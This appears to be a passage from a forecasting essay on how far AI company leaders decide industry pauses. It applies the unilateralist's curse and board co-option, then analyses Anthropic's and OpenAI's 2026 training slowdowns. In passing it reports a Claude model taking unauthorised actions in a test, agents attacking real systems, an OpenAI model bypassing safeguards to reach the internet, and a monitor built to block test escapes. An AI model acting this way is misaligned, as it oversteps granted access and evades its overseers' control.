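Sah and Stiglitz noted that a project often needs several approvals within a large company, but only one company in the market has to approve it for it to go ahead. If one company rejects a dangerous project, another may pursue it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this causes trouble even when everyone wants only the common good. In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is actually harmful and each has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, then

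P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, each person has a 16% chance (p) of going ahead. With five people, the chance that at least one does is 58%. The person who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone, so this can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish.

The same problem arises in reverse when an initiative needs everyone and any one participant can spoil it, as with a pause by the whole industry. If five companies would each pause with an independent chance of 0.7, the chance that all of them pause is

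0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

One leader can therefore do much more to prevent a joint pause than to bring one about. If he has a weight of 0.7 and his q rises by 30 points, his own company becomes 21 points more likely to pause. There is only a 24% chance that the other four companies all pause, so a joint pause becomes 5 points more likely. But if his company is certain to go ahead, a joint pause is impossible.

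Companies' decisions are unlikely to be independent. The same incident could alarm all five leaders, and some have said they would pause if the others did. If all five always made the same choice, the chance of a joint pause would be 70%. The true figure probably lies between 70% and the figure for independent decisions, though competition could lower it if a leader sees his rivals' pause as an opportunity to get ahead.

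Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, hold a majority vote or demand a higher estimated benefit before they act alone. In one version of their model, four people who cannot consult one another should each act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. An AI company that followed this advice would treat rivals' restraint as evidence of danger, but its leader often cannot tell why a rival has not released a model.

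Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice, that people who defied their peers have often brought about progress. Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War if he had deferred to colleagues with access to the same documents. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on the objection. It seems weaker for the release of a dangerous model than for a leak or an unpopular theory, because the harm could be far larger and impossible to undo.

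### When the leader chose the others

The formula can mislead a forecaster who counts directors as independent when they owe their seats to the leader. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. As this share rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. The share of independent directors appointed before the chief executive was a better predictor of how well the board monitored him than the usual measure of independence.

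At a company whose founder has always been chief executive, every director arrived after him, so it is more useful to ask who chose them. Directors he chose would probably reduce both a and b. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes one view that such directors protect managers from short-term pressure, and another that they fail to protect shareholders. Both could be true for a pause, because a loyal board would help a cautious leader resist investors who wanted a release but would also let a reckless leader ignore a warning.

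Poor judgment can spread through appointments too. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A leader who judges danger badly may also choose deputies who judge it badly, so b may be lowest at the company where a high b matters most.

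### When a crisis changes the inputs

The values of a and b for an ambiguous test result will not apply after a public disaster. Suppose half the warnings a company receives are clear and half are ambiguous.

| | Clear warning | Ambiguous warning |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Leader's weight | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The leader matters less after a clear warning because others would probably impose a pause if he refused. But a forecaster who combined all these decisions would find that the company paused 90% of the time when the leader wanted to and 11% of the time when he did not. The difference between these rates gives a weight of 0.79, which is higher than the true weight in either situation. Clear evidence persuades the leader and everyone else at once, so his wishes match the company's decisions more often than his power alone would explain. A forecaster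 can avoid this mistake by estimating the weight separately for each kind of warning.

### When the leader expects resistance

The value of q should describe what the leader would want if nobody could stop him. Suppose he wants to go ahead in ten cases and the board would block four of them. If he foresees this and announces those four pauses as his own decisions, the record will show no overrides. An outsider would then set b at zero when it is really 0.4, and would overstate the leader's weight by the same amount.

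Directors also give way before a vote, so the vote alone can hide their disagreement. At one company that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, the board wanted to cut the annual budget substantially. The chief executive said he regarded its interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his budget.

### When there are few cases

Even a complete record would contain too few disputes to estimate a or b precisely. If leaders refused a pause in three similar disputes and nobody overruled them, b could still be as high as 63%, because at that value there would be a 5% chance of seeing no override in three disputes. With ten disputes and no override, the upper limit falls to 26%. Disputes from different companies and years are less informative than these calculations imply, because b probably varied among them.

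A forecaster should therefore give a range. If plausible values run from 0.1 to 0.4 for a and from 0.05 to 0.3 for b, the leader's weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.85.

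## What the slowdowns of 2026 show about who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed their own work more than once between July and November 2026. Nobody is publicly known to have overruled a leader in any of these cases, so the slowdowns show more about what leaders want than about who could stop them.

### A letter the leaders also signed

In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had attacked real computer systems, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". (Clark put the number at about 1,337.) The signers asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), and they wanted the effort to be international (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

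Amodei signed the letter, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, so it can't count as an override. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option of slowing down, which makes it less likely that Amodei signed only to keep up with his staff. It would help to know who drafted the letter and how many of Anthropic's employees had signed before he did.

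Signing also committed the leaders to very little. A leader who mainly fears falling behind can happily ask a government to impose a slowdown, because it would apply to his rivals too.

Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that the two companies announced soon afterwards, but the attacks that prompted the letter also gave the companies their own reasons to pause. Dated internal instructions could show whether either pause began before the letter and so could not have been a response to it.

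### Two rivals pause after similar incidents

Anthropic's first known pause of the year covered only part of its training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models after three incidents it had disclosed in July, and briefly suspended its own tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model had kept acting as if it were in a simulation after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet.

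During the pause, Anthropic's staff built a program that watches a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape from a test. Most reinforcement learning had restarted by the time of the announcement, although staff still had to review some environments by hand.

OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Altman and Amodei have been rivals since Amodei left OpenAI, yet they responded similarly to similar incidents. Under the replacement test, this suggests that neither man's personality mattered much. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a halt once a model reached the Critical threshold, and Anthropic could see how the public had received OpenAI's pause before announcing its own. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

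Staff pressure seems a weaker explanation at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had recently left, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who used to lead safety teams. OpenAI therefore paused when it had fewer senior people whose job was to demand a pause. The departures themselves may have alarmed Altman, but the attack is enough to explain the pause.

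Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director who had voted to dismiss Altman, welcomed the company's pause. She argued that laboratories need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not they take it by choice, and that pacing does not mean a delay of fixed length. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. A leader who chooses an ad hoc pause can choose differently after the next incident.

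### What Amodei promised in September

In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer.

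He proposed three steps, and committed Anthropic to only the first of them without waiting for others:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Slowing down was part of the second and third steps. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training. A forecaster in September should therefore have raised *q*, the chance that Amodei would want a short pause, but could reasonably have expected him to wait for his rivals.

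In February, when Anthropic dropped its old promise to pause, it likewise argued that a company that stopped alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The examples of restraint in its October prospectus had cost it revenue, but none had delayed the training of a stronger model. So the next decision departed from what Anthropic had said and done before about slowing down alone.

### The delay announced on 30 November

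Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at that time. It moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

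The decision affected staff but not the models that customers already use. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring in the preceding months, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models).

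Both of OpenAI's halts followed incidents. The September halt came after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic had no new scandal in November that would have pushed almost any chief executive towards a pause, so its delay is a better test of a leader's beliefs.

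It is hard to establish how much Anthropic gave up. The company has published no estimate in dollars, and Amodei described the loss in time. He cited the few months that usually separate American companies and a lead over Chinese ones that is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks would be almost half of that lead. It would be between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese rival. These fractions assume that the rivals lose no time of their own and that Anthropic gains nothing from the wait. The transfer of more than 100 people could be the larger loss, since those who moved earlier did so indefinitely.

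Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 that day, or 15.9%, to $106.45, so investors did not treat the delay as a loss. Each founder's roughly 240 million shares gained about $3.5 billion, though the founders have pledged to give most of them away. Other news may have contributed to the rise, including unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI. Amodei could not have been sure beforehand that the shares would rise, but the delay is still weaker evidence of his willingness to lose money than his refusal, under an explicit threat, to accept the Pentagon's terms.

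### Who "we" were

Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the delay. He might have meant himself and a few executives, the seven co-founders or the whole board. No public account gives the date of the decision or explains who proposed the delay, whether anybody objected, whether the directors voted, or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust heard of it beforehand. When Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, but that was months before the delay.

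Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development goes ahead, so Amodei and Kaplan probably both agreed. Kaplan wrote publicly in favour of pacing four days after the announcement. The founders control just over half of the general vote and the trust can fill a majority of the board, but nothing suggests that either used those powers.

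A pause that a leader wanted is very little evidence of his weight in the decision, because it shows only that nobody reversed it in time. Suppose a forecaster thought it equally likely that *a*, the chance that others reverse such a pause, was 5% or 30%. Seeing one pause survive would raise the forecaster's probability for the lower figure from 50% to just 58%. The case provides no information about *b*, the chance that others would have imposed a pause on an unwilling Amodei, unless they did impose this one and let him announce it as his own.

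The replacement test and the leader's weight give different measures of Amodei's influence here. Kaplan and Clark signed the staff letter, and Kaplan has written that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so a co-founder who succeeded Amodei might well have delayed the same run. If Amodei's weight were 0.6, and he had an 80% chance of wanting the delay and his successor had a 70% chance, replacing him would have lowered the chance of a delay by only six percentage points. An outside successor chosen to increase profits could have differed from him far more.

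### Five explanations for the delay

The order of events fits a change in Amodei's beliefs. In June, he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable in the previous few months. By September he wanted slower progress, and in November Anthropic delayed a model. He also had unusually good evidence for his worry about speed. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

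But many of his employees shared his belief, and some had been pressing the company. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the delay. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. The delay did not include the ban on recursive self-improvement that the protesters wanted. Still, staff pressure may have made a delay more attractive to a leader who already favoured one.

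Amodei denied that a new incident, or a credible concern about one, was responsible. The lessons of July could still have been a reason, since he had told the industry to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. The encryption rumours would matter if they were true, but Anthropic has not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown or based on mistaken information.

Anthropic probably chose when and how to announce the delay partly because it expected regulation. A new Congress was due to take office in January, and calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Amodei set out the delay in an essay that was mainly a proposal for legislation, and he said Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrated its belief in his principles. He could therefore have been both lobbying and sincere. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post was suspicious because the six weeks would end around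 the time the new Congress took office.

Another commenter on the post suggested that perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The "delay" would then be an ordinary gap between runs, and this explanation would weaken the case for the leader's influence more than any other. Someone replied that such a deception, after so public a statement, would invite whistleblowing. The transfer of more than 100 staff also suggests more than an ordinary gap, though it does not prove that the run would have started in November.

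Internal records could distinguish the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Amodei's beliefs changed | Memos in which he argues for a delay before staff or critics demanded one |
| Staff pressure | An earlier plan by Amodei to go ahead, followed by objections or threats to resign |
| A security incident | An incident report, or a finding by the embedded evaluators, from shortly before the decision |
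| Expected regulation | Discussions that link the length of the delay to the election or the new Congress |
| Commercial timing | A schedule from before the decision that already put the run in January, or chips already assigned to other work |

On the public evidence, Amodei's beliefs best explain why Anthropic was willing to delay, and politics helps to explain why he announced it as he did. Commercial timing is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because outsiders can't see the original schedule. Knowing when Anthropic made the decision would also help to test that explanation. If it decided before its shares began trading on 19 November but waited until after the sale to say so, commercial considerations would seem to have influenced at least the announcement.

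### What six weeks bought

Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic delayed a pretraining run but did not stop research and development. Its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the January run may start from a better position than the November run would have.

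The project's estimates for waiting periods like Anthropic's 14-day rule are larger because such rules slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The estimates assume that the rule applies to one new model after another.

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
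| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are all medians of wide distributions, but they suggest that Anthropic's 14-day rule could do more than the training delay to slow the arrival of dangerous systems, if the company kept to it, even though the rule sounds less dramatic.

Lifland and Amodei can both be right because they measure different things. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because of their effect on Anthropic's position in the race, while Lifland estimates how much they delay the danger. A company could lose much of its lead and delay the danger by only a few days. Lifland's figure also leaves out the effect of what Anthropic does with the time. If its security staff made the next model much harder to steal, the six weeks could reduce the danger without delaying it.

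In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered even the waiting period hopelessly short. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude remained before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, waiting 14 days after each would gain 84 days. He objected that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt that wait alone. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

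A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the opposing argument in numbers. Suppose things go well with a probability of 80% if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But the calculation leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to stop. If a joint slowdown would go well 95% of the time, then stopping alone is the better choice when the chance *x* of bringing one about satisfies

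0.95x + 0.6(1 − x) > 0.8

which means that *x* must exceed about 57%. If Anthropic were no safer than its rivals, so that things went well 60% of the time either way, any chance of a joint slowdown would justify stopping. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much safer Amodei believes his own company to be, and he is not a neutral judge of that.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

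Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and requiring safeguards before each step up. In the proposal, OpenAI said that wanting to keep people in control was a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. The two founders also credited competition with driving progress and helping to prevent power from becoming concentrated, so they presumably want companies to keep competing below each limit.

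Pachocki had already suggested a measure for such limits. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability *p* to each piece of text that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the pieces that actually came next, and its perplexity is

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower values mean better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures although, as he wrote, they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each laboratory cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

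On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he warned that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could keep improving its models at that stage without crossing the limit.

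Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the best open models (range 35% to 75%). If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

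Shared limits could make a pause depend less on one leader's fear of losing, since his rivals would stop at the same point. Published figures would also let outsiders see when a company had crossed a limit. But if each company adopted the limits on its own, as Pachocki suggested, a leader could probably abandon them as easily as Anthropic withdrew its old promise to pause.

No comparable training pause by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI is publicly known. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the summer letter, but Nolan names only Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that endorsed it. Earlier statements by the other three companies' leaders give little reason to expect a pause soon. Hassabis thought he would support one if everyone joined, but he no longer runs Google's laboratory. Zuckerberg is more afraid of being too slow, and Musk was starting xAI when he called for a pause in 2023.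 If only Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a limit, the other three would be free to overtake them.

### From six weeks to a year

A short delay is only weak evidence that a leader would accept a long one, because many leaders who would refuse a year-long pause can still see the advantages of a six-week delay. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 20% chance that a leader would ever accept a year-long pause. If 90% of leaders who would accept one would order a six-week delay, and 50% of those who would not accept one would also order it, then seeing the short delay raises the forecaster's estimate from 20% to about 31%.

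A long pause would also meet more resistance. In six weeks Anthropic's investors, suppliers and staff have little time or reason to object. In a year the company might lose its lead and some of its best researchers, while bills for computing capacity kept arriving. The formula for the chance of a pause gives very different results with illustrative values for the two cases:

| | Six weeks | One year |
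|---|---|---|
| Leader wants the pause (q) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Others reverse it (a) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Others impose it on an unwilling leader (b) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a pause | 74% | 12% |

Amodei's opposition to stopping AI development altogether supports a low *q* for the longer pause. The company's record is inconclusive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not.

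Short pauses could still make longer ones easier by giving staff practice at stopping work and restarting it safely, a benefit Lifland sees in the 14-day rule. But they could also make longer ones less likely if a company that has already delayed a model can tell its critics that it has done its part. The first real evidence should come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin. If they are not, and a rival has released a stronger model in the meantime, Amodei would give up much more by delaying again than he did the first time.
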